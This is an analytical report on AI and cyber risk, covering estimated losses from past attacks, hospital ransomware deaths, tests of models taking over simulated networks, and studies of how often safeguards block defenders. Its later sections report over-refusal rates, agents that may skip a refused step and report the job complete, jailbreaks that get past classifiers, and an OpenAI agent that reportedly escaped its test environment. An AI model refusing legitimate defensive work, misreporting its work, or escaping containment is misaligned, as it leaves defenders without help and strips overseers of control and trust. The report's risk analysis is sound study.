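In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected public estimates for 24 cyber events that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 prices. The estimates total about $356 billion over 27 years, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. The table shows the costs of four of the later events in the prices of the time.

| Event | What happened | Johansmeyer's choice | Range of estimates |
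|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | A worm locked files for ransom | $4 billion | No differing estimate |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A Russian program posed as ransomware but destroyed data | $10 billion | $3–57 billion |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Ransomware hit a company that processes US medical payments | $1.6 billion | No differing estimate |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers | $1.7 billion | $1–5.4 billion |

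No event on Johansmeyer's list reached OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. The most expensive was the SoBig worm of 2003, at $73 billion in 2025 prices.

The estimates are poor, as Johansmeyer admits. Many come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses, which seem to copy from one another. The figure for Change Healthcare is what its parent company expected to lose, so it leaves out losses at hospitals and pharmacies.

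Johansmeyer also argues that cyber catastrophes have become rarer and milder, since 82% of the losses date from 1998 to 2004. But many of the early figures come from one firm, Mi2g, which other experts accused of exaggerating. If Mi2g's figures are too high, the catastrophes have cost even less in total than Johansmeyer calculates, but the decline since 2004 is also smaller than it looks.

Johansmeyer's list of 24 catastrophes leaves out ordinary crime. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) reports estimates of the yearly cost of all cyber incidents that range from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion. Such a wide range means that nobody has measured the cost well. But even the lowest estimate is nearly three times what the 24 catastrophes cost over 27 years, so most of the cost evidently comes from smaller incidents. If AI makes small attacks cheaper, total losses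 could grow a great deal without any single catastrophe.

### Deaths in hospitals

The best evidence on loss of life comes from American hospitals. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, studied 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. It looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because the attack could not have changed which patients the hospital admitted. It compared changes in their death rates with changes at unaffected hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and separately with changes at hospitals attacked later.

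In this early version of the study, deaths in hospital rose by 20.7% on the first comparison, which was marginally significant, and by 36% on the second. The increase in the published version is 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The early version found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. One possible reason is that some patients who died in hospital would otherwise have lived only a few weeks longer.

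SecureWorld (2024) reports, from the same research, that about three in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, and about four do during an attack. That amounts to between 42 and 67 extra deaths over the six years, or less than one per attack. The full toll is probably higher, since these figures cover only Medicare patients.

It is much harder to show that an attack killed a particular person. In June 2024 a Russian gang attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The two worst-affected hospital groups had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. Officials later confirmed that 170 patients were harmed, The Independent reported. One patient died, and the hospital's investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed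 to the death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first case in which health officials publicly confirmed a link between a cyberattack and a patient's death.

Both cases would have been worse without outside help. The London hospitals could not match blood to patients, so they gave everyone type O, which is safe for all, and this contributed to a national shortage. In the United States, nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients that attacked hospitals turned away. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at those nearby hospitals, but the extra patients did strain them. When an attack disabled four hospitals for a month in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had longer waits and more stroke patients, according to the American Hospital Association (2023).

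### How fast damage spreads, and what has stopped it

The accidental CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 showed how quickly a fault in one shared component can spread. The company sent out a faulty update to its security software, which customers had allowed to update automatically. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Technicians often had to repair them one at a time. An attacker who took over such an update system could use it to send out code designed to do more damage.

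NotPetya spread in a similar way. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it reached at least 65 countries. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack. With that copy and its other backups, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days.

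WannaCry had a kill switch. Before locking any files, the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address on the first day of the attack to track the infections. To his surprise, this stopped the worm from spreading, although it did not unlock files that were already locked.

In December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine's power grid and cut off about 225,000 customers. Electricity workers limited the damage by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. A second attack a year later cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour.

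The attacker's own aims can limit damage too. A ransomware gang usually wants its victim to be able to recover, because a company that cannot get its files back has little reason to pay. But an attacker with a particular target may still fail to contain the attack. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, puts NotPetya's damage in Ukraine at $560 million. If that figure and the $10 billion total are both right, about 94% of the damage fell outside Ukraine, Russia's target.

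### Would these limits hold against many attacks at once?

Most of these limits worked because the rest of the world was still functioning. AI could let attackers run many operations in parallel and try a different way into each target, so no single patch or filter would stop them all. The last column of the table is a judgement about that situation.

| What limited the damage | Where it worked | Would it hold against many AI-run attacks? |
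|---|---|---|
| Backups | Maersk | Partly. Copies kept offline would survive, but victims would compete for the same specialists to rebuild their systems. |
| Manual operation | Ukraine's power grid | Often, if the equipment has manual controls and enough staff know how to use them. |
| A kill switch | WannaCry | Unreliably. A developer can cut off attackers who use its hosted model, but not those who run an open-weight model themselves. |
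| Help from neighbours | Hospitals | Not if the attacks hit a whole region together. |
| The attacker's aims | Most ransomware | Less well. With more attackers, it is likelier that one of them wants to destroy things. |

Shared suppliers make simultaneous failures more likely. Currat and colleagues note that three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure and each had a significant outage in 2025. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) warns that banks share much of their software and many open-source components, so a model that finds one flaw may expose many banks at once.

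Hardware limits how AI could spread. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, points out that the most capable models need extremely expensive machines that exist almost only in data centres. He therefore sees no chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves onto hijacked computers and run there (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). This limit would stop a worm that carries a leading model, but not a criminal who directs attacks through a hosted model or rents machines to run a weaker one.

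### Estimates of an extreme attack

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world (Lloyd's, 2023). They estimated that 107 countries would together lose $2.2 trillion in economic output over five years in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the most extreme, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion.

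Lloyd's gave the three versions a combined probability of about 4% over the next five years, giving an expected loss of $140 billion. But it also calls the mildest version a one-in-30-year event and gives it a probability of 3.32%, which is the chance in a single year. If the probabilities are annual, the chance of such an attack within five years is about 18%, and the expected loss over that period is more than four times as high.

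Johansmeyer gives little credence to such scenarios because modellers have so few real events to extrapolate from. The average loss in the Lloyd's scenario is about ten times the combined cost of all 24 of his historical events. The comparison is loose, since Lloyd's counts five years of lost growth and many of the historical estimates have no stated method. The historical record also doesn't rule out the Lloyd's scenario. Even if such an attack had a 4% chance of happening each year, there would be about a one-in-three chance of 27 years passing without one.

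A 2015 Lloyd's study estimated that a cyberattack on the power grid of the northeastern United States could cost from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) compared past blackouts and found that those caused by cyberattacks had been less severe and easier to remedy than people feared. He considers it highly improbable that a cyberattack will cause a blackout affecting tens of millions of people. But there have been very few such attacks, and Ukraine's operators could still work their equipment by hand.

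Insurers expect much milder effects on their own business. *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos*, by CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, gives a 10% chance that claims will exceed insurers' plans by 20 percentage points of premium income. But insurers can limit by contract what they pay, so their losses can stay small even when the total damage is large. According to Currat and colleagues, insurance covers only about 1% of the world's cyber losses, and policies often exclude attacks by states.

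### Harm that nobody can undo

Johansmeyer expects limited losses mainly because much cyber damage is reversible. In War on the Rocks, he compares cyberattacks with Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of places needing physical repair, many of them hard to reach. After a cyberattack, the buildings and power lines are usually still standing, and a company can often restore its software from a backup.

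The damage from stolen secrets can be permanent. A hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. In 2020 the hacker published some of the therapists' notes and demanded money from individual patients. Securing the database could not make the notes private again, and the company went bankrupt the next year. The theft of US government personnel files that came to light in 2015 included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who cannot change them as they would a password.

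The scale of a data theft has little to do with how long a service is down. Change Healthcare eventually restored its systems, but the thieves had taken data on about 190 million people. Backups don't reduce this kind of harm, and a patch can only prevent further thefts. Most victims may never suffer any visible loss, but some will face fraud or blackmail years later.

Some companies do not recover. The German insurer Einhaus filed for insolvency in 2025 after a ransomware attack in 2023. Economies can absorb such failures more easily than the owners and employees can. Even when a hospital is working normally again within three weeks, its recovery comes too late for patients who died during the attack.

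### Have scarce skills prevented something worse?

No cyberattack is known to have killed large numbers of people at once. Sceptics take this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could hijack enough computers to take over the internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, survive on the machines or escape the police. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne accepts that AI agents pose real threats, but says that being able to hack many things is not the same as controlling everything, let alone killing everyone.

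Skilled attackers have been scarce. If that is what kept past cyberattacks small, they are a poor guide to future ones, because AI may ease the shortage. The European Systemic Risk Board expects AI to take over the most technical and labour-intensive parts of attackers' work. It cites a British government test in which a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average, and by July 2026 the newest could complete all of it.

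The shortage of skilled hackers cannot explain the whole record. Russia, the United States and China have employed such hackers for decades, and none of these states is known to have caused mass deaths through a cyberattack. Likely reasons are that they fear retaliation and that a state that wants to destroy something usually has more dependable weapons. Easier access to expertise changes neither reason. It matters more for groups that would like to cause mass deaths but have lacked the people to try. These groups would still have to turn control of a computer into physical harm, which can require detailed knowledge of a particular plant and a way around safety devices that do not depend on its computers.

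Criminals are more numerous than such groups and have a steadier motive, though they gain nothing from killing people. If American hospitals suffered ten times as many attacks as in 2016–21, and the death rate per attack stayed the same, about 70 to 110 more Medicare patients would die each year than if there were no attacks. That toll would be serious but far below a pandemic's. This estimate assumes that the attacks come one at a time, so that a nearby hospital can still take the patients.

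## What does AI add to the tools attackers already have?

The number of extra hospitals criminals attack because of AI depends on what they could already do without it. The fourth premise is that attackers already have such strong tools that one more model helps them little.

### What attackers had before AI

Someone who wants to break into the clinic from the earlier example can buy or download most of what they need. Scanners search the internet for machines with known flaws. Metasploit is a free collection of ready-made exploits that penetration testers use every day and criminals can also download. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, lets security firms imitate an intruder who is already inside a network, and criminals run pirated copies of it. An attacker can also buy a stolen password instead of exploiting a software flaw. Ransomware developers rent out their software, usually for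 a share of the ransom.

In Verizon's study of data breaches, 31% began with an exploited flaw. A model that was good only at finding flaws would have added little to the attacks behind the other 69%.

Attackers also use tools designed to test a client's defences. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named six such packages that let an AI model run an attack largely by itself. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving these packages, but this doesn't show what share of attacks depend on them.

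### Counting only the difference

A list of everything attackers could do with a model exaggerates its danger if they could do most of it anyway. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed counting only the marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what would happen without it. They were writing about open-weight models, but the method works for any model. An assessor picks a specific threat, finds out how much harm it already does and how well existing defences work, and estimates what the model adds. The assessor also considers how easily defenders could counter the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the estimate.

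Suppose criminals with existing tools break into 100 clinics a year. With a new model, they would break into 130 if the clinics did nothing. But the clinics use the model too, and fix enough flaws to bring the number down to 115. Withholding the model from everyone would then prevent 15 break-ins a year. If criminals could soon get an equally good model elsewhere, withholding this one would only delay the increase.

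Anthropic applies similar reasoning in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it proposed in July 2026. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets four scores:

- how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many kinds of attack or target it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
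- how easily an attacker could obtain it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated zero overall, whatever the other scores would have been.

A jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but it would give attackers nothing new today because the flaw is publicly known. Attackers can still harm anyone who never installed the patch, but they don't need the model to do it.

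A moving baseline can hide a gradual increase in danger. If five models in a row each let criminals break into 10% more clinics than the one before, each increase would look small, but together they would raise break-ins by 61%. OpenAI's framework avoids this by comparing new harms with what people could do using the tools of a fixed year, such as 2021. A fixed year is better for measuring how dangerous AI has become, but the moving baseline suits decisions about restricting one model, because that restriction can't take away the tools attackers already have.

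Anthropic's scale also leaves out part of the marginal-risk method, since none of its four scores measures how defenders would respond. The first score depends on whether the help is useful to experts as well as novices, so the scale may underrate a jailbreak that lets beginners do what experts find routine.

### What the strongest models can do alone

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test on a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to take over a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

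AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two versions of OpenAI's Astra had broken in on every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the newer Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

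*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions for reaching it. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. A skilled person has to do that work when using scanners and exploit collections, so this is good evidence that the strongest models add something to the tools attackers already have.

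The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, Zero Energy had no real users and none of the old, forgotten equipment that makes many company networks easier to enter.

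The pace of improvement also determines how soon a baseline goes out of date. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin. They did so well on AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that the test could no longer measure them properly.

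In all these tests, models worked alone. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A controlled study of this uplift would give some people a model and others only existing tools, then compare how far each group got. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of this kind in biology, in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Earlier biology studies had found little or no effect. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence of attackers using AI in cyberattacks comes mainly from incident reports, which rarely show what AI contributed.

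The Zero Energy result still implies that even a beginner who could run such a model without its safeguards would gain at least the ability to attack a network like that one. It is harder to infer how much the model would help an expert, who might have got in without it.

### What AI has done in real attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its models to automate, by its own estimate, 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Three months later Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI had mostly made existing methods faster or let attackers use them more widely, and had rarely created new kinds of attack. They thought AI had very likely contributed to the growth of phishing but had played only a limited part in the growth of data theft.

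Several later incidents went further. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, in which a model found previously unknown flaws and escaped from its test environment. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen, a US government contractor that sells cyber services, concludes that the model has become the attacker. The July case shows that AI can use previously unknown flaws in a real intrusion. But no criminal was directing the AI, so the case is weaker evidence of what criminals can do.

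Other AI break-ins that summer were less inventive. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

The NCSC said in November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The AI packages used in these attacks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. But the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness, and it judged that they offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Criminals and spies seem to be using AI in much the same way. One of the packages, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European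 Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

It is less clear whether AI has raised the total number of attacks. Early in November, officials said that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. AI-assisted attacks could become more common without raising the total if criminals are using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws did grow much faster after June, but it counts flaws rather than attacks, and attackers may use a flaw once or thousands of times.

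### Were attacks already automated?

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm, thinks people greatly overestimate what AI adds. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he points out that attacks have spread without human help for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins reckons that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

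Hutchins also argues that criminals have little reason to build anything with AI. They want whatever is cheap, easy and good enough, and they can usually rent a finished service that works better than what a model would make for them. He has studied the internal systems of large criminal operations for over a decade, so he has more direct knowledge of this than most commentators. He partly blames security companies with products to sell for the impression that criminals are building with AI. News sites spent weeks covering PromptLock as "the first AI-powered ransomware", but it turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

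Hutchins is right that speed is nothing new. But a worm uses the same method on every machine it reaches, and fails on any machine without the flaw it exploits. Adapting an attack to a particular network used to take a skilled person. The Astra models did that work in the Zero Energy test, so it is fairer to compare the time they took with the hours an expert would need.

Cheaper expertise makes smaller targets worth attacking, as in the earlier example of the clinic. If that attack took $5,000 of labour and had a one in ten chance of success, it would be profitable on average only if the ransom were more than $50,000. If the labour cost $168, the price of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, the ransom would only have to be more than $1,680 with the same odds. Attackers have other costs, such as laundering the money and getting hold of a model that will help them, so the break-even ransom would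 be higher. But many organisations that couldn't pay $50,000 could pay a few thousand.

Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, similarly expects incidents to rise because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. He does not claim that AI has led to any new attacks. Bengio and colleagues found that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI.

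Hutchins wrote in early September that most attackers were not adopting generative AI, "at least not yet". The rise the NCSC has seen since then suggests that more of them are, although most may still not be using it. Hutchins and the NCSC largely agree on the remedy. He says established defences stop even the fastest attacks, and the NCSC says good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Their disagreement matters most for organisations that lack those defences.

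### How long does a restriction keep attackers behind?

Attackers who can't use the strongest models can turn to open-weight ones, which are less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap by finding the closed model that each open-weight model matched and comparing their release dates. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison using a combined index of cyber ability.

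| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Models released January–September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI's short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | 6–7 |

Open-weight models do worse on long attacks than on short tasks. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks. AISI also did not try especially hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so their real gap with closed models may be slightly smaller.

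When AISI and its US counterpart tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, it did far worse than the leading models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Models are improving so quickly that this 44-point gap may represent only a few months of progress.

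Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of open-weight models, which are also cheap to run. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheap model that stalls on difficult networks can still help a criminal who tries thousands of poorly defended ones. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks it sees largely to free hacking packages combined with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to other companies' models.

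Restricting the strongest models would therefore do little to stop the attacks now becoming more common, but it could delay attacks on better-defended networks, like the one only the Astra models could break into. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so if open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one should match it between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the gap may change, and its measurements don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Illegal resale could give some attackers access sooner, though they would still have to get past the safeguards.

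Organisations in Verizon's study typically took 43 days to patch a flaw completely, so four to seven months is about three to five times as long. A well-run company can prepare in that time, especially if it can use the restricted model to find its own weaknesses. It is too short for an operator of industrial controllers who has to wait for the next planned shutdown to install patches, and it doesn't help a clinic that never installs them.

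## How often do AI safeguards block defenders?

Delaying attackers by a few months is less useful if the same restriction also delays the people who repair the software. The most detailed evidence on how often that happens comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams keep live computer systems running while professional hackers attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, examined 2,390 requests from the competition and three language models' answers to them.

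Most earlier safety tests counted every refusal as a success. CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, did measure how often a model refuses harmless requests (its "false refusal rate"), but Campbell and colleagues point out that it used artificial exercises.

The students were all defending systems with permission, so the study treats every refusal as a mistake. The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

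| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| Stating authorisation / not stating it | 21.8% / 11.6% |

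Refusal rates differed widely by wording, but the differences are based on few requests. Judging by the percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the eleven attack words the researchers searched for, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were for requests with none of those words. About 135 requests mentioned authorisation, for instance by stating that the writer was on the defending team. The models refused half of the requests that had both an attack word and such a statement, the highest rate in the study, but there were only about ten of these requests.

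Individual words only weakly predict which requests these models refuse. Campbell and colleagues trained small prediction programs and gave them pairs of requests, one refused and one answered. A program that used only the attack words and the statements of authorisation identified the refused request 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning was right 83% of the time. Refusals therefore seem to depend on how close a request's subject is to an attack, and much defensive work is close. For example, a student who wants to remove a malicious program may ask how it survives a restart, which is almost the same question that somebody writing one would ask.

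Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why stating authorisation might make a refusal more likely. The claim may mark the request as sensitive, or the models may have learned to treat it as a sign of misuse because people trying to get past safeguards often make it. When the researchers rewrote requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and the paper doesn't describe resending the original wording for comparison.

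The published example also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a refusal is wrong. A user who wanted to train a team asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. An intruder could use the same program. Llama refused the request, then answered a reworded version.

### How reliable are these rates?

Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by having a program search the answers for phrases that signal a refusal, some of which also occur in helpful answers. One search pattern matches "potentially malicious", so a model that examined a suspicious file and correctly called it that would count as having refused. This could inflate the refusal rate for malware analysis in particular.

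Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and classed 35% as refusals, while the program classed 50% as refusals. Their figures imply that 65 of the 100 answers the program flagged were refusals, and that it missed five among the other 100. The program flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 answers cannot have been an ordinary random sample. If the same error rates held for the full set, about 100 of the 291 counted refusals would be wrong, but about 105 real ones would be missing, so the total would hardly change. The researchers' conclusion that the published rates are upper bounds therefore does not quite follow, though the estimate of missing refusals is shaky because it comes from only five answers.

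The comparison between models is loose too. The paper does not state whether all three received the same requests, and models phrase refusals differently. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much phrasing can affect measured refusal rates, using newer models and a mixture of harmless and harmful requests. Searching for typical opening phrases gave refusal rates of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Claude Opus 5, while judging the content of the answers gave 20.9% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway, and Opus 5 declines in a conversational tone that the search misses.

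The Scale AI study included no malicious requests, so it cannot show whether the models refused attackers more often than defenders. It also doesn't show that refusals weakened anyone's defence. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they give no result. If a model refuses a student's request, the student can reword it or do the job by hand. The researchers worry more about AI agents that work without a person, because an agent might skip the refused step and report the job complete.

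In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) writes that the models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage that had already happened, but not when the request also contained attack words or a statement of authorisation.

### Do newer models refuse less?

The Scale AI study tested models from 2024. Tests of newer models give very different results depending on how closely the work resembles an attack.

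Developers' filters rarely interfere with ordinary office work. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), AI agents carried out business tasks that each had a suspicious and a harmless version. Filters ended 10 of 13,500 runs, all on suspicious versions. The models included Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, so this is good evidence that current filters can avoid disrupting most businesses. But this result covers only filters, and models can also refuse tasks themselves.

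Programming tasks trigger the filters more often. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a test of coding agents on computers whose rules denied them certain privileges. Safety interventions ended 73 trials, and the largest single source was Claude Opus 5's refusals on cybersecurity grounds. Nineteen of the 73 were on tasks that were impossible under the rules. Another 51 were failures on tasks that had a solution, so the interventions prevented at most 51 successes. In one of the test's three settings, 12 of the 20 flags raised on Opus 5 came on tasks where the agent had to try a forbidden operation, and such an attempt can resemble an intrusion.

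Incident response is even closer to an attack, because the responder has to handle the attacker's tools and commands. *SecRespond* (2026), a test in which models investigate ten simulated break-ins, includes a worm that spreads through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at that scenario and produced no report, while the older Opus 4.6 handled it quite well. The published overall result for Opus 4.7 leaves the scenario out. On one of the test's two scores, Opus 4.7 averaged 79.0 over the other nine break-ins, slightly ahead of Opus 4.6's average of 78.2 over all ten. Counting the refused scenario as zero would lower Opus 4.7's average to 71.1.

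The highest refusal rates come from work that differs from an attack only in its purpose. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on finding flaws in 13 Android apps and writing exploits for them. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though the researchers had Anthropic's verified access. The researchers saw no refusals in the transcripts available for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.2. These safeguards therefore depend heavily on the developer and can become stricter from one model to the next.

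The agent's exploit still succeeded in 11 of the 66 runs with a refusal, because the agent had saved it before the refusal or carried on afterwards. Opus 5 succeeded against 6 of the 13 apps when the agents acted as a malicious program on the victim's phone and had two attempts at each app. GPT-5.5, which did not refuse, succeeded against the same number.

Much of the blocking now comes from classifiers. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests from many fields that resemble harmful ones, *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that a classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A developer can make a classifier stricter or more lenient without retraining the main model, so it partly chooses how many defenders are blocked.

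### Why Anthropic blocks requests it thinks are harmless

Anthropic made that choice openly when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers work in two stages. A quick check of the model's internal activity flags anything about cybersecurity, and a separate AI model then helps decide whether to block it. Because of the wide safety margin described earlier, the classifiers also block requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless.

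An invented example shows how many harmless requests such a margin can block. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 security requests are harmful. At one setting, the classifier stops 90 of them, along with 2% of the harmless requests, or 198. At a more cautious setting, it stops 99 harmful requests and 15% of the harmless ones, or 1,485. The second setting stops nine more harmful requests and 1,287 more harmless ones, or 143 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one. Harmful requests are rare, so even a modest error rate among harmless requests means the classifier blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

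The margin is also meant to limit the harm from jailbreaks, many of which get only slightly past a classifier and unlock one narrow behaviour. If the classifier blocks only dangerous requests, such a jailbreak lets something dangerous through. With a wide margin, it usually unlocks something harmless that the classifier was blocking as a precaution. Anthropic says this happened when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards.

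At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That rate is a poor measure of how often they interrupt security workers, because it covers all users, most of whom never ask the model about security. If 2% of sessions were security work, the safeguards could interrupt every one of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%. The figure also includes interruptions related to biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, so it is equally consistent with few interruptions to security work. It also counts each interrupted session once, however many times the safeguards triggered in it.

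When a request to Fable 5 was blocked, it was usually sent to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of being refused, and the user got a notice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended this arrangement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without the safeguards, so the public would realistically have been using Opus all the time instead of being sent back to it 5% of the time.

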